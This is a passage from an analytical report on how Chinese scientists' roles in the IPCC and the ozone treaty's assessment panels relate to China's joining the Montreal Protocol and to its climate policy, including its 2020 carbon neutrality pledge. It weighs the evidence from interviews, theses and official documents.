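The Administration also brings other parts of the state into the reviews. During the fifth cycle it organised 16 reviews of IPCC drafts and other products, with more than 2,400 participants from 18 sectors, according to Gao. That averages about 150 people a review, though many presumably took part several times. Gao says the government takes part mainly to maintain "the rights and interests of developing countries from a scientific perspective" and to keep the findings objective. This suggests that at least some reviewers were reading the drafts for threats to those interests.

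### Posts on the ozone panels

China's longest-held leadership post on the ozone panels was co-chair of the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel. Tang Xiaoyan, an atmospheric chemist who also advised the government in Beijing, held it until 2012. The treaty's parties then endorsed another Chinese scientist, Shao Min, to succeed her in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/20*. Shao and a British co-chair, Nigel Paul, left in 2019. Krishna Pandey of India and Paul Barnes of the United States replaced them under UNEP's *Decision XXXI/12*.

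No Chinese scientist is among the four current co-chairs of the Scientific Assessment Panel. China's remaining posts after 2019 were under the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which has the most bearing on funding. Zhang Jianjun co-chairs its committee on medical uses and chemicals. The parties renewed his term for four years in 2019 and again in 2023, when UNEP's *Decision XXXV/21* also gave Zhang Shiqiu another year as one of the panel's senior experts.

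One would expect this pattern from a government that cares mostly about funds and industry. The appointment rules could also produce it, since Beijing can nominate members of the technology panel but only suggest authors for the science panel. China also has a very large chemical industry, and any committee on chemicals would want someone who knows it.

NOAA lists 27 lead authors and co-authors for chapters 5 to 7 of the science panel's 2026 assessment. Two work in China and 12 in the United States. Yu Pengfei of Jinan University is one of two lead authors for the chapter on solar radiation management (proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight) and its effect on ozone. Bai Fuli of Peking University is a co-author of the chapter on scenarios and information for policymakers.

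### The American withdrawal from the IPCC

The United States has supplied far more IPCC authors than any other country, but even before its government left, its share fell for three decades, from almost 30% in the first assessment to about 10% in the sixth. This was largely because scientists from other countries joined. By Tandon's counts, the number of American authors then dropped from 74 to 55. Inside Climate News reports a much steeper fall, from 210 in the fifth cycle to 46 in the seventh. The two sources evidently define an American author differently, and the figure of 210 may include special reports.

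The US government began pulling back from the IPCC in February 2025, when the panel met in Hangzhou for the first session China had hosted. The Trump administration refused to let American officials attend, cut the funding for a technical support contract and ordered federal agencies to stop IPCC work, according to The Telegraph India's *As world gasps over Trump-Zelenskyy clash, IPCC meet minus US ponders climate*. The State Department also cancelled its usual author nomination process. The American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, and ten American universities with IPCC observer status set up a web portal and ran the nominations themselves. NOAA had eight authors in the sixth cycle and has one in the seventh, who retired from the agency in April 2025.

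On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to leave 66 international bodies as soon as possible, in a text printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The list includes the IPCC and the UN climate convention but not the Montreal Protocol. It is unclear whether the IPCC regards the United States as having left. In March 2026 Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) still described the IPCC as having 195 member countries, the same number that press reports had given a year earlier.

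The IPCC has lost American money. The United States was its biggest funder, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), and in October governments meeting in Addis Ababa failed to agree a budget for the rest of the cycle. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that this left the IPCC with a "serious funding crisis".

China has not filled the places Americans gave up. Nearly twice as many seventh-cycle authors work in the United States as in China. Katherine Calvin, whom the administration dismissed as NASA's chief scientist, was still a co-chair of Group III when the IPCC announced its authors in 2025.

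### Why the counts cannot measure influence

Chinese scientists have written for every IPCC cycle, co-chaired one Working Group for more than two decades and held senior posts in ozone assessment. Their participation, the first step towards cooperation, is therefore well established. The counts cannot show whether Chinese officials changed any policy because of what these scientists said.

The United States has 699 entries in Tandon's database, almost four times China's total, yet its government ordered its agencies out of both the IPCC and the climate convention. Having many authors does not by itself make a government cooperative.

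China's conduct in the current cycle supports the same conclusion. The Working Group co-chairs proposed a timetable under which governments would approve all three reports by September 2028, in time for that year's UN review of progress on climate change, the "global stocktake". China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the countries that want more time. They argue that a fast schedule shuts out scientists and officials from poorer countries, while some of those pushing for 2028 suspect them of stalling. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026) reports that China also played down the reports' importance to the stocktake. The Addis Ababa session was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable, and the IPCC set aside 1–3 December 2026 to resume it online (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, 2026).

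China has held this position since at least 2019, when Gao responded to calls to tie the IPCC's cycle to the stocktake by saying that the panel should stay neutral on policy and respect the "inherent way of scientific assessment". Zhang Xiaoye is one of the co-chairs who proposed the 2028 timetable. He may or may not have favoured it himself, but having a Chinese scientist in that post did not lead his government to support it.

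## How China came to join the ozone treaty

China joined the Montreal Protocol on 14 June 1991, almost four years after the first governments signed it. By then a chemist at Peking University had been studying ozone loss for seven years, and rich countries had agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs. The evidence of how the research and the funding each affected the Chinese government is better than usual, because a researcher interviewed officials in the ministries concerned and the government has published some of its delegations' reports.

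*The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano, 2003) gives the fullest account. Between April 1997 and June 2001, mostly in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, Jimin Zhao interviewed officials at the national environment agency, the State Planning Commission and the Ministry of Chemical Industry, as well as local inspectors, professors, factory managers and World Bank and UN staff. The footnotes usually give the date and the person's employer but seldom a name. Officials were recalling events seven to ten years old, and some were by then running foreign-funded projects, which gave them a reason to stress how much the money mattered.

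*中国の初期環境外交と地球環境問題をめぐる国際交渉* (Otsuka 2021), a Japanese study of China's early environmental diplomacy, draws on reports that Chinese delegations wrote for their own government in 1989. These reports are better evidence of motives because the delegates were not writing for foreign donors, though officials chose which papers to publish.

### Tang Xiaoyan and Song Jian

Tang Xiaoyan graduated from Peking University in 1954 and was among the first in China to teach and research environmental science. In 1984 she began to study the effects of ozone loss and how much China might add to it. According to Zhao and Ortolano, her work attracted national attention and prompted Song Jian, who ran the State Science and Technology Commission, to send observers to a UN working group on ozone in Rome in May 1986. They date China's part in the negotiations from that meeting and say scientists played "a major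 role" in persuading leaders that the ozone layer needed protection.

This is the best evidence that Chinese experts influenced the decision, but it is limited. Zhao and Ortolano cite interviews for most of what they say about the ministries, but none for this passage. China had also encountered the subject before Rome. Otsuka notes that it sent an observer to the 1985 conference in Vienna that adopted the framework convention on ozone. But its interest was not very strong. The American negotiator Richard Benedick recalled that China and India sent hardly anyone to the workshops that followed the Vienna conference, although the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) offered to help with the cost.

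Still, the story is plausible, since Tang needed to convince only one senior official. Song accepted the scientists' explanation of the damage and used it to argue that rich countries should pay. In October 1989 he told the State Council's environmental commission that the countries that grew rich first had destroyed the ozone over Antarctica in the process and were now pushing the responsibility onto poor ones. He said China should attend every important environmental meeting and argue back.

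### The ministries and the trade ban

China made no commitment by sending observers, but joining the treaty would impose costs on particular industries. The ministries responsible for those industries disagreed about whether China should join.

The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that China would have to import the substitutes for CFCs and that factories making the old chemicals, most of them new, would close. The State Planning Commission opposed the treaty at first because it thought that China lacked the money and technology to replace the chemicals and that joining would slow growth. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised the makers of household refrigerators, disagreed. It argued that giving up CFCs would do little economic harm if substitutes were available, and it wanted its factories to be able to export.

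China was concerned about Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, which bans trade between parties and non-parties in CFCs, halons (chemicals used to fight fires), and products that contain or are made with them. If China stayed out, it could not sell refrigerators made with CFCs to any country that had joined.

In 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, asked the environment agency to coordinate a review of the costs and benefits of signing the treaty. The ministries taking part were preoccupied with trade. Some officials involved felt that China had an international duty to cut production, but Zhao and Ortolano base this on interviews at the environment agency, where that view would be most expected.

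The trade ban probably threatened China's imports as well as its exports. According to the same study, imports supplied 40% of the CFCs and 10% of the halons that China used in 1991. A country outside the treaty stood to lose its suppliers as they joined, and Chinese factories could not yet make enough to replace the imports. Zhao and Ortolano don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their figures.

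The review ended with an agreement that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid to developing countries. Zhao and Ortolano base this on interviews in three agencies and on Oksenberg and Economy's *China's Accession to and Implementation of International Environmental Accords 1978-95* (1998), which compares China's handling of five treaties on subjects from endangered species to tropical timber. The condition suited both sides of the dispute. Aid would meet the planners' objection that China could not afford the change, and membership would keep the refrigerator makers' foreign markets open.

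### Bargaining for a fund

At the UN environment conference in Stockholm in 1972, two years before scientists linked CFCs to ozone loss, the Chinese delegation said that industrial countries should finance international environmental work. It also wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to give poorer countries their environmental technology for free. Otsuka traces China's later position on ozone to these demands, so the terms on which China joined can't have originated with Tang and her colleagues.

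In London in March 1989, China's delegates argued that those who emitted more should cut more, and called for an international fund for research on substitutes. In Helsinki in May, they submitted a written proposal for a fund. They called the Protocol's purpose and principles good and most of its provisions acceptable, but said that some were very unfair. They did not dispute the science, and they accepted that the controls had to become stricter.

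India, which also expected to make far more CFCs, campaigned alongside China. Both argued that developed countries had done most of the damage and that developing countries had to deal with poverty and disease first. They could also threaten to make the treaty ineffective. China was the developing world's largest producer and consumer of ozone-depleting substances, and its production and consumption could grow quickly. By 1997 it accounted for 34% of world production and 30% of consumption. Its share was presumably smaller when it joined, since rich countries had not yet phased out CFCs and halons and China was still a net importer.

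In their report on Helsinki, the delegates warned that holding out too long for looser rules could turn world opinion against China, and that staying outside the treaty for years would be very disadvantageous. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had indicated that the parties could accept China's position that it would struggle to meet the targets without suitable substitutes. On that basis, the delegates recommended joining as soon as possible. At least some Chinese officials were therefore ready to join before a fund existed, but the government waited two more years.

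In June 1989 the army killed protesters in and around Tiananmen Square, and Western governments imposed sanctions. China joined the Vienna Convention on 11 September, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ratification declaration notes*. The convention contained no controls on chemicals, so China could look cooperative without restricting its use of them. A Chinese history that Otsuka cites credits environmental diplomacy with helping the country break through the sanctions. China had asked for the fund before the killings, so its isolation cannot explain that demand, though it may explain why China then became easier to deal with.

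At the London meeting of June 1990, talks on the Multilateral Fund had stalled, and the Indian delegation would not compromise on its principles. The Chinese delegates called their own press conference to say that China intended to join, and Benedick thought this moved the negotiations forward. The resulting London Amendment created an interim version of the fund. A month later, the State Council's environmental commission adopted a set of principles for all such negotiations. Under these principles, developed countries were chiefly responsible for global environmental damage and had to provide new and additional money, while China should take an active part to raise its prestige and make a good impression.

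China acceded to the Protocol and the London Amendment on the same day in 1991, so it was never bound by the version of the treaty without a fund. It had known the science since at least 1986, and the trade ban had been in the text since 1987, but neither had been enough to make it join. The ban gave China a strong reason to join on some terms, and the fund seems to have determined when it did. But money alone does not explain the decision, given what the delegates wrote about isolation.

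### What the fund changed

Zhao and Ortolano call the fund the "dominant incentive" for China to comply. By the end of 2025 its Executive Committee had approved $1.576 billion for China, and $1.478 billion had reached the country by the end of 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In July 1990 an international team estimated the extra cost of China's first three years of cuts at about $42 million.

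To qualify for money, a developing country had to produce a national plan (a "country programme"), set up an ozone office and report its data every year. China did all of this promptly. The State Council approved the country's programme in January 1993, and the fund's committee approved it two months later. In 1996 the government said it would meet the Protocol's requirements provided "sufficient funds are made available" and the needed technology arrived. Officials wanted to phase the chemicals out well before the deadlines, partly because they feared developed countries would lose interest and stop paying.

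Money did not bring results at first. In 1996 China overshot the voluntary targets in its programme by 94% for production and 65% for consumption. The environment agency had little experience managing projects and had left out the local bureaus that normally enforce pollution rules. Some industrial ministries also had reason to exaggerate their use of the chemicals so they could claim more money.

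Performance improved after the agency brought in the local bureaus in 1997 and the fund began paying for whole industries instead of single projects. Each year's payment then depended on meeting that year's target. Halon makers bid the price at which they would close production lines, and the agency accepted the lowest bids. By 1999 halon production and consumption were both about 44% below their 1995–97 average, and China had met its first binding limit on CFCs. *Implementing international environmental treaties in developing countries*, a follow-up study, also found funding by sector much more effective than funding by project. Several things changed within two years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the payments.

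Differences between industries are more revealing. Household refrigerator makers cut their use of CFCs faster than foam makers, although the technical change was relatively simple for foam. *Implementing the Montreal Protocol in China* attributes much of this to demand, including the influence of the global market and multinational companies. More than 1,000 small foam firms received nothing from the fund, and many had not heard of the fund or the rules. Most such firms sold only to local markets, and the foam industry's CFC consumption rose between 1991 and 1997. If leaders had acted mainly on the scientific advice, they would probably have shown more concern about factories that neither exported nor received grants. But weak administration could also explain the neglect, since the government may not have known where these factories were.

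Domestic sales mattered too. In 1993, refrigerator makers that wanted to meet European requirements persuaded the government to introduce an environmental label. Many other manufacturers then adopted the label because they expected it to help them sell to Chinese customers. By July 1998, 27 manufacturers had it, out of fewer than 40 in China.

Some of the government's behaviour fits a concern for reputation better than a wish for money. When the fund ran short in 1994, China offered to wait for its own payments so that other countries could receive theirs. In 1999 it spent about $2.2 million to host the treaty's annual meeting in Beijing. The environment agency also had its own motives. It had won control of the ozone programme, although three stronger ministries also claimed it, and success helped it take over other international work. In 1999 its ozone office had more than 40 staff, half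 of them temporary, while the whole agency employed about 200.

China now presents its elimination of ozone-depleting substances as a national achievement. A vice-minister said in September 2025 that the country had eliminated about 628,000 tonnes, over half of the total for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China makes significant contribution to ozone layer recovery* (2025). China has also had to answer for illegal CFC-11 production, which *China's Enforcement of International Environmental Agreements* examines.

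### Methyl bromide and the later amendments

By the mid-1990s China had an ozone office, was receiving grants, and had a scientist at the head of one of the treaty's panels. Yet according to the Ozone Secretariat's dates, the government took much longer to accept later amendments to the treaty than it had taken to accept the London Amendment. If scientific participation made the government more cooperative, it should have accepted the later amendments at least as readily.

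| Amendment | Year adopted | China joined | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1990 | June 1991 | 1 year |
| Copenhagen | 1992 | April 2003 | Over 10 years |
| Montreal | 1997 | May 2010 | Almost 13 years |
| Beijing | 1999 | May 2010 | Over 10 years |
| Kigali | 2016 | June 2021 | Almost 5 years |

Zhao and Ortolano, who finished their article before China accepted the Copenhagen Amendment, attributed the delay mainly to methyl bromide, a pesticide the amendment brought under control. It works on many crops and pests, and Chinese farmers used it widely. Later decisions required developing countries to freeze their use by 2002, cut it by 20% in 2005 and end it by 2015. Farmers in developed countries had alternatives for almost every purpose, but each tended to suit only certain crops and pests, and the Chinese government wanted to test them in local soils and climates.

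The environment agency pushed for China to ratify, but the Ministry of Agriculture and the State Bureau of Tobacco Monopoly opposed ratification and prevailed for years. Tang co-chaired the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel throughout this period, so the government was better connected to the panels than when it joined the treaty, but it took ten times as long to act as it had then.

This also suggests that a grant is not always enough to make China join an agreement. Ratifying the Copenhagen Amendment would have made China eligible for more money to test alternatives to methyl bromide, but it stayed out because it wanted the test results before committing and could not get the money for the tests without committing. Officials had no substitute for methyl bromide that they trusted, whereas with CFCs they could see both a substitute and an export market. Strong ministries also backed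 those likely to lose out from controls on methyl bromide.

The comparison is imperfect because the two decisions involved different chemicals, and officials may have found the evidence about methyl bromide less pressing than the hole over Antarctica. Farming also does not explain everything in the table. The Beijing Amendment added no further methyl bromide reductions, yet China accepted it only in 2010, on the same day as the Montreal Amendment. For the Montreal Amendment, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists a State Council decision of 30 January 2010 and entry into force on 17 August.

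A later dispute over HFCs, the CFC substitutes that turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, followed a similar course. *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons* (Hart 2013) describes how China, India and Brazil held up a proposal to cut HFCs, which more than 110 countries supported. Chinese chemical companies had invested heavily in HFCs and lobbied against the cuts. The environment ministry, which led the ozone delegation, was too weak to overrule them, and the more powerful planning commission did not want to act through a treaty that another ministry handled.

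China shifted its position on HFCs in June 2013, when Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed to work together on reducing them. Hart attributes this to the growing likelihood of restrictions in China's main export markets and to the planning commission's decision to treat HFCs as part of its own climate work. New findings about the atmosphere had little to do with either reason, though the commission's interest depended on knowing that HFCs warm the climate.

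### What the scientists contributed

Taking part in a scientific assessment cannot have led directly to China joining the ozone treaty, because China joined first. Tang became co-chair of one of the treaty's panels in 1993, two years after China joined, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Professor Xiaoyan Tang* (2025). The panels did not exist when she began her research in 1984.

Findings did reach leaders by another path, from Chinese research to Song Jian. Judging by Zhao and Ortolano's account, the government would probably have started paying attention later without Tang, and might then have had less time to organise its campaign for a fund. It is less clear whether the science changed the leaders' view of China's interests. By 1989 Chinese delegates treated ozone loss as real and urgent, and the report on Helsinki said that China, as a large country and a user of CFCs, needed to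 develop substitutes. But the ministries calculated the cost of joining from exports, factory closures and the price of new technology. Haas's theory partly fits this case, since experts defined the problem, but Falkner's emphasis on industry explains the terms better.

The scientists had most influence over how China carried out the treaty. Tang led the drafting of the country programme from 1991, again before she joined the panel, so her work for the government may have helped her to get the post. Between 1996 and 2005, her Peking University colleague Hu Jianxin led or helped to write almost all of China's industry-by-industry plans for phasing out ozone-depleting substances. The Ozone Secretariat's *Jianxin Hu CV 2022* (2022) also lists his membership of the treaty's technical committees from 1997 onwards and a study he led to support the government in the Kigali negotiations. He was thus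 planning China's use of substitutes while assessing them for the treaty's parties. This overlap could have given China practical knowledge missing from published reports, though his CV cannot show that it did.

This kind of participation also helps a government that is seeking funding. Zhang Shiqiu, another Peking University professor, conducted studies for the country programme and co-chaired the task force that estimates how much money the Multilateral Fund needs. The government nominated her as a senior expert in 2022. The nomination form, which the Ozone Secretariat published as *TEAP*, listed her knowledge of the fund's operations and of developing countries' financial needs as qualifications.

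## How IPCC science reached Chinese climate policy

Research on ozone reached China's leaders through one chemist and one senior official. Climate research has reached them through more channels, including a letter to the Communist Party leadership, a standing committee of experts, national reports modelled on the IPCC's, and academics who travel with China's negotiators.

In the late 1980s the Chinese government treated climate change as a matter for scientists and diplomats and did little about it beyond research, according to Stensdal's *Chinese Climate-Change Policy, 1988-2013* (2014). A decade later officials saw it as a question of economic development, and by 2007 they had made it a national priority. Stensdal attributes the change partly to how a coalition of experts used its knowledge and partly to social and economic conditions in China.

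It is hard to say how much experts and other factors each shaped Chinese climate policy, and harder to say how much of the experts' influence came from the IPCC. Few people are well placed to find out. According to Zhuang's *Understanding China's climate policy*, foreign academics lack access to information, while Chinese academics tend to know either international relations or climate change but not both.

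### The 2005 letter and the Expert Committee

In June 2005 the scientists Ye Duzheng and Qin Dahe, with other members of China's national academies, wrote to the Party's Central Committee to propose a committee of climate experts. The government created the National Climate Change Expert Committee in early 2007, and most of its members were meteorologists and atmospheric physicists. This account comes from Baark's 2023 working paper for the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, *Shaping China's Climate Change Epistemic Community*.

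Ye helped set up a national committee on climate research in 1985, three years before the IPCC existed. When Qin signed the letter, he was co-chair of the IPCC's Working Group I and head of the China Meteorological Administration. His IPCC work presumably kept him up to date and gave him some standing, but as head of a state agency he could have written to the leadership without it. Baark doesn't quote the letter, so it is unclear whether the signatories relied on IPCC findings or on Chinese research.

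Before 2007, China's negotiating positions came largely from a coordination group of officials, which the government had formed in 1990 and restaffed in 1998 and 2003. In 2007, a new committee gave scientists a formal place beside the officials. Baark sees this as the government recognising an epistemic community.

Baark uses the term more loosely than Haas did. Haas meant networks that cross borders, whereas Baark's community is Chinese with links abroad, and it includes officials as well as scientists. Baark names Xie Zhenhua as one of its three leading figures. Xie headed the Chinese delegation at the UN climate talks from 2007 and joined the Expert Committee only in 2016. Counting the chief negotiator as a member makes the claim that the community influenced policy partly true by definition, because his own decisions then count as its influence.

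The committee's existence and membership are certain. The letter probably led to the committee's creation, given what it asked for, but the government was also expanding its climate bureaucracy for other reasons at the time. From mid-2007, for example, provinces and cities set up their own climate offices on orders from Beijing.

Most claims that scientists caught the leaders' attention come from the scientists' side. The Beijing Climate Centre, part of China's weather service, wrote that suggestions from Qin and others at the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory assembly, had "caused great attention of China's central leaders". Gao (2016), also a participant's account, says China has increased its understanding of climate change by taking part in IPCC assessments and producing its own. Briefings of ministers after each IPCC report would be a more direct route to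 policy, but Baark mentions none, and without minutes or briefing papers an outsider can't tell what ministers heard.

### China's own assessment reports

Chinese experts compiled national assessment reports on climate change in 2007, 2011 and 2015. In *Experts and the science-policy interface in China's climate policy*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Chen (2022) describes them as imitating the design of the IPCC's reports while concentrating on the effects of warming on China.

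Chen sets out their findings alongside those of China's official submissions to the UN climate convention. Most were bad for the country. Yields of wheat, maize and double-season rice had fallen, though those of single-season rice had risen. River flows had changed little in the south but had dropped at every measuring station on the northern rivers. Rising seas were eroding the coast and pushing salt water into the soil.

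A Chinese official can learn little about the Yellow River from a global average, and a national report can fill that gap. If Dimitrov is right that governments respond to knowledge of harm that crosses borders, this kind of evidence should matter most. Copying the IPCC's format is weaker evidence of influence, since it may only be what Johnston calls mimicry, and anyone can copy a format from a published volume. Running a review on that scale takes practical knowledge, which Chinese IPCC authors and the Meteorological Administration probably supplied, though this is an inference.

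IPCC findings also appear in government policy documents. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that then ran climate policy, issued a national climate programme in 2007. The programme cites the IPCC's third assessment by name for the finding that human emissions had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years (NDRC, 2007). The government's 2008 white paper, *China's Policies and Actions for Addressing Climate Change*, opens with a 0.74°C rise in global temperature between 1906 and 2005 and a projected further rise of 1.1 to 6.4°C by the end of the century. It credits these figures to "the latest scientific research", but they come from the IPCC's 2007 fourth assessment. Qin had co-chaired the working group responsible for that assessment's volume on physical science.

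Chinese measurements entered the documents just as quickly. The 2007 programme put China's warming over about a century at 0.5 to 0.8°C. A year later, the white paper gave 1.1°C, using the Meteorological Administration's newest observations.

So the findings reached the people who drafted national policy, and this is among the best-supported links between the IPCC and Beijing, but that doesn't show they changed the policy. The 2007 programme listed China's contributions to slowing climate change as economic restructuring, energy efficiency, hydropower and other renewables, ecological work and family planning. China had not introduced family planning to protect the climate, and it had economic reasons for most of the rest. The programme also quoted the passage of the UN climate convention that makes poor countries' efforts depend on money and technology from rich ones, and puts development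 and ending poverty first. China had made much the same argument about ozone in 1989.

The World Bank, like the IPCC, was an outside influence on the programme. Chen notes that the NDRC ran a research project with the bank between 2005 and 2007 on developing the programme and extending it to the provinces.

### From Ding Yihui to He Jiankun

Two of the three people Baark studied were scientists who became deputy heads of the Expert Committee in 2007. Their careers show a change in the advice the government wanted.

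| | Ding Yihui | He Jiankun |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Meteorology, especially monsoons and extreme rain | Engineering physics, then management science |
| Base | National Climate Centre, as its first director from 1994 | Tsinghua University, where he ran the Laboratory of Low-Carbon Energy from 2008 |
| IPCC post | Vice-chair, then co-chair, of Working Group I | None in Baark's account |
| Main question | What will warming do to China? | How can China cut its emissions? |
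| Other advisory work | Analysis for climate negotiators | Researcher for the State Council's Counsellors' Office from 2012; adviser to delegations at UN climate talks |

Ding argued that human activity had become a more important cause of climate change than natural factors, at a time when that view was only slowly gaining acceptance in China. He also worried about damage within the country and wanted climate models suited to Chinese conditions. At the National Climate Centre, he built up a network of 700 scientists.

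The clearest known case of IPCC work feeding into a Chinese negotiation came before the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009. A group under Ding, a former IPCC co-chair, worked out what the IPCC's fourth assessment meant for China and gave the results to the country's negotiators. Ding's participation in the IPCC could plausibly have added something to the analysis, because he would have known better than an ordinary reader which findings were firm. But Baark's source is a Chinese press article from the time of the summit, and it doesn't show whether the analysis changed what the negotiators wanted or only helped them to argue for it.

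He Jiankun thought researchers had spent long enough on why China should develop with lower emissions and should now work on how it could do so. This work requires models of power stations, factories, technology costs and economic growth, which his laboratory built to project China's economy under different limits on carbon emissions. He had direct access to the top of the government through the Counsellors' Office, which advises the State Council.

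As the government's questions shifted from atmospheric physics to energy, the advice it received depended less on Working Group I, where China was strongest. The IPCC can survey the literature on mitigation in general, but a Chinese planner choosing between coal and nuclear plants needs cost figures for China and a model of its grid.

Baark relies mainly on published profiles, press interviews and official documents, and conducted no interviews himself. He chose three people to illustrate the community's influence, so his paper can't show how often the government ignored such people. He also makes some errors, such as dating the IPCC's first assessment to 1992 instead of 1990.

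### Studies of the expert community

*The Power of Advice* (2010), Jost Wübbeke's report for the Fridtjof Nansen Institute in Norway, was an earlier attempt to measure experts' influence. Wübbeke compared research organisations at different stages of policymaking and found that semi-official institutes and certain universities could have a very high impact. To explain why some organisations had more effect than others, he examined their administrative links to the government, the quality of their knowledge and their personal ties.

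Of these three, IPCC service would most obviously improve the quality of an expert's knowledge. It might also bring useful contacts, but an institute inside a ministry has a channel to officials whether or not its staff have written an IPCC chapter. In a 2013 article on the same community, Wübbeke found that its government-backed members tended to see science as a tool for supporting the government's political work, whereas Haas's experts press a policy aim of their own. If Wübbeke is right, agreement between Chinese experts and officials may reflect the experts' loyalty rather than their influence.

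Chen's thesis covers 1990 to 2020 and draws on by far the most interviews. Chen interviewed 67 people on three trips between 2014 and 2016, 53 of them in Beijing and 14 in Guangzhou. Of these, 43% worked at universities and 21% at semi-official think tanks. Only two worked in government, although many others had served as delegates at UN climate talks or in the IPCC, or had been temporarily transferred to a government department. Such transfers resemble the ministry posts that Haas thought made experts' influence last.

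Chen found that the way science and politics combined varied by level of government. On foreign policy, experts gave Chinese negotiators what Chen calls "ammunition", which already mixed the two. On national policy, experts supplied enough scientific advice, but policymakers added political considerations before deciding. For example, experts and officials disagreed over whether to choose a carbon tax or carbon trading until top policymakers settled the matter in 2011.

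Experts had the most influence in the provinces. Guangdong's officials knew little about climate policy when Beijing told them to act on it, so they had researchers draft the plans, consult industry and even do administrative work. Chen rated the experts' impact on the province's low-carbon pilot programme at between four and five on a five-point scale. Officials who commissioned a study usually asked for a full report and a short draft policy, and tended to read the draft policy. None of this depended on the IPCC, since the demand came from Beijing and the province lacked people who could write a plan.

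The way Chen chose cases and interviewees probably makes experts look more influential than they are. Chen selected Guangdong partly because experts there were known to have an unusually high impact. The thesis counts people as experts only if they try to influence policy, which leaves out IPCC authors who simply went back to their research. In Beijing, Chen began with contacts at three institutions known for climate advice, including Tsinghua, and asked each interviewee to suggest others. Academics also have an interest in describing their advice as important, and the sample included only two serving officials, which left little chance to hear the government's view.

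Edward Wang's *China's Participation in Global Governance on Climate Mitigation* makes the strongest claim for experts' influence. Wang argues that epistemic communities, and above all their Chinese members, made it easier for China to move from refusing any numerical target to accepting limits on carbon intensity (emissions per unit of economic output). In this account, foreign pressure forced China to respond, and the experts its leaders consulted about how to do so were very influential. But Wang adds that the leaders did not consult everyone, so they may have picked experts who already agreed with them. If foreign pressure came first, the experts shaped China's response but did not prompt it.

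Experts' public statements are little help in separating the two. *Strategic Narratives in China's Climate Policy*, which draws on leaders' speeches, media reports and 21 interviews, treats the government, the experts and the official media as a single "discourse coalition". An expert in such a coalition would publish the same words whether they agreed with the official line or only repeated it.

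### The IPCC as a contest over interests

Some Chinese scholars see China's participation differently. In 2016, Xiao Lanlan treated the IPCC as a contest over national interests. On this view, a government sends scientists and officials to keep the reports from damaging its position in later negotiations, so a large Chinese presence would reflect what China had at stake rather than what it had learned.

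Chen describes how Chinese experts promoted the principle of counting each country's emissions per person over its whole history and developed a "carbon budget" proposal for international negotiations. Counting past emissions favours China over countries that industrialised a century earlier, and dividing by population favours it further. Gao's account of why the government takes part is consistent with these examples.

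But a government can't use these arguments without accepting much of the science. A limited carbon budget makes sense only if emissions cause warming and the warming is dangerous. By 2007 China had accepted in its official programme that humans were causing warming, and its negotiators argued about who should pay and who should cut first, much as they had over CFCs. Xiao's view therefore explains China's position on sharing the burden better than why Beijing accepted that there was one. The IPCC probably helped persuade Beijing of that, though Chinese climatologists were reaching similar conclusions from their own records.

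### The Tsinghua research and the 2020 pledge

Xi Jinping told the UN General Assembly in September 2020 that China's carbon emissions would peak before 2030 and that it would reach carbon neutrality by 2060. This is China's most important climate commitment and the subject of the strongest claim that experts influenced the country's climate policy.

In 2019 Xie Zhenhua stepped down as China's special representative on climate change and became senior adviser to a large research group at Tsinghua that included He Jiankun. The group studied how far China would have to restructure its economy, and what new technology it would need, to reach ambitious low-carbon goals by 2050. It produced a long assessment with pathways to carbon neutrality and estimates of the emission cuts, costs and environmental effects. Baark writes that this research "supported the decision" to make the pledge and that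 Tsinghua's calculations were the basis for it. Xie became climate envoy again in February 2021, five months after the speech.

Baark's evidence for this is thin. Baark cites slides from He's own presentation for the claim about the calculations, and the text of Xi's speech for the claim that the research supported the decision. The speech shows what Xi announced but not why. The group's synthesis report appeared in a Chinese journal's eleventh issue of 2020, so it was probably published after the pledge. Xi's advisers could have seen drafts or heard the results from Xie, whom the report lists as giving general guidance. Chen's interviews can't confirm this because they ended four years before the pledge.

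Even if the leaders saw the results, the order of events fits more than one explanation. The modellers may have persuaded them that neutrality was affordable, or the leaders may already have wanted a long-term goal and asked Tsinghua whether it was feasible and by what date. Chen distinguishes between experts pushing their findings on officials, officials asking for advice, and the two shaping each other's work. The 2005 letter looks like experts pushing. The Tsinghua project looks more like an official request or a joint effort, because Xie, the country's most experienced negotiator, advised it and was back in office soon afterwards, although he may simply have retired and then changed his mind.

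Domestic research produced the estimates of what carbon neutrality would cost China, which required a model of the Chinese economy. The IPCC does no modelling of its own, but it probably supplied the idea of the goal. Its 2018 special report found that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate, and that holding it there would require net carbon dioxide emissions to fall to zero around the middle of the century. China's target of neutrality by 2060 is recognisably a response to that finding, though its date is somewhat later.

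However, anyone could have read the 2018 report, and China would have faced the same expectations even if no Chinese scientist had worked on it. Some members of such a large team may well have been IPCC authors, but Baark doesn't identify anything, such as a modelling method, that they brought back to Tsinghua from that work. Present evidence suggests that IPCC findings influenced the pledge and that Chinese modelling probably influenced it more, but nobody has shown that China's seats in the IPCC had any effect on it.

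### Energy, air pollution and industry

Some of China's reasons for cutting emissions had little to do with the climate. Energy accounted for about 78% of the country's greenhouse gas emissions in 2014, according to official figures that Chen cites. Almost any policy that saves coal therefore counts as climate policy, even if it has another purpose.

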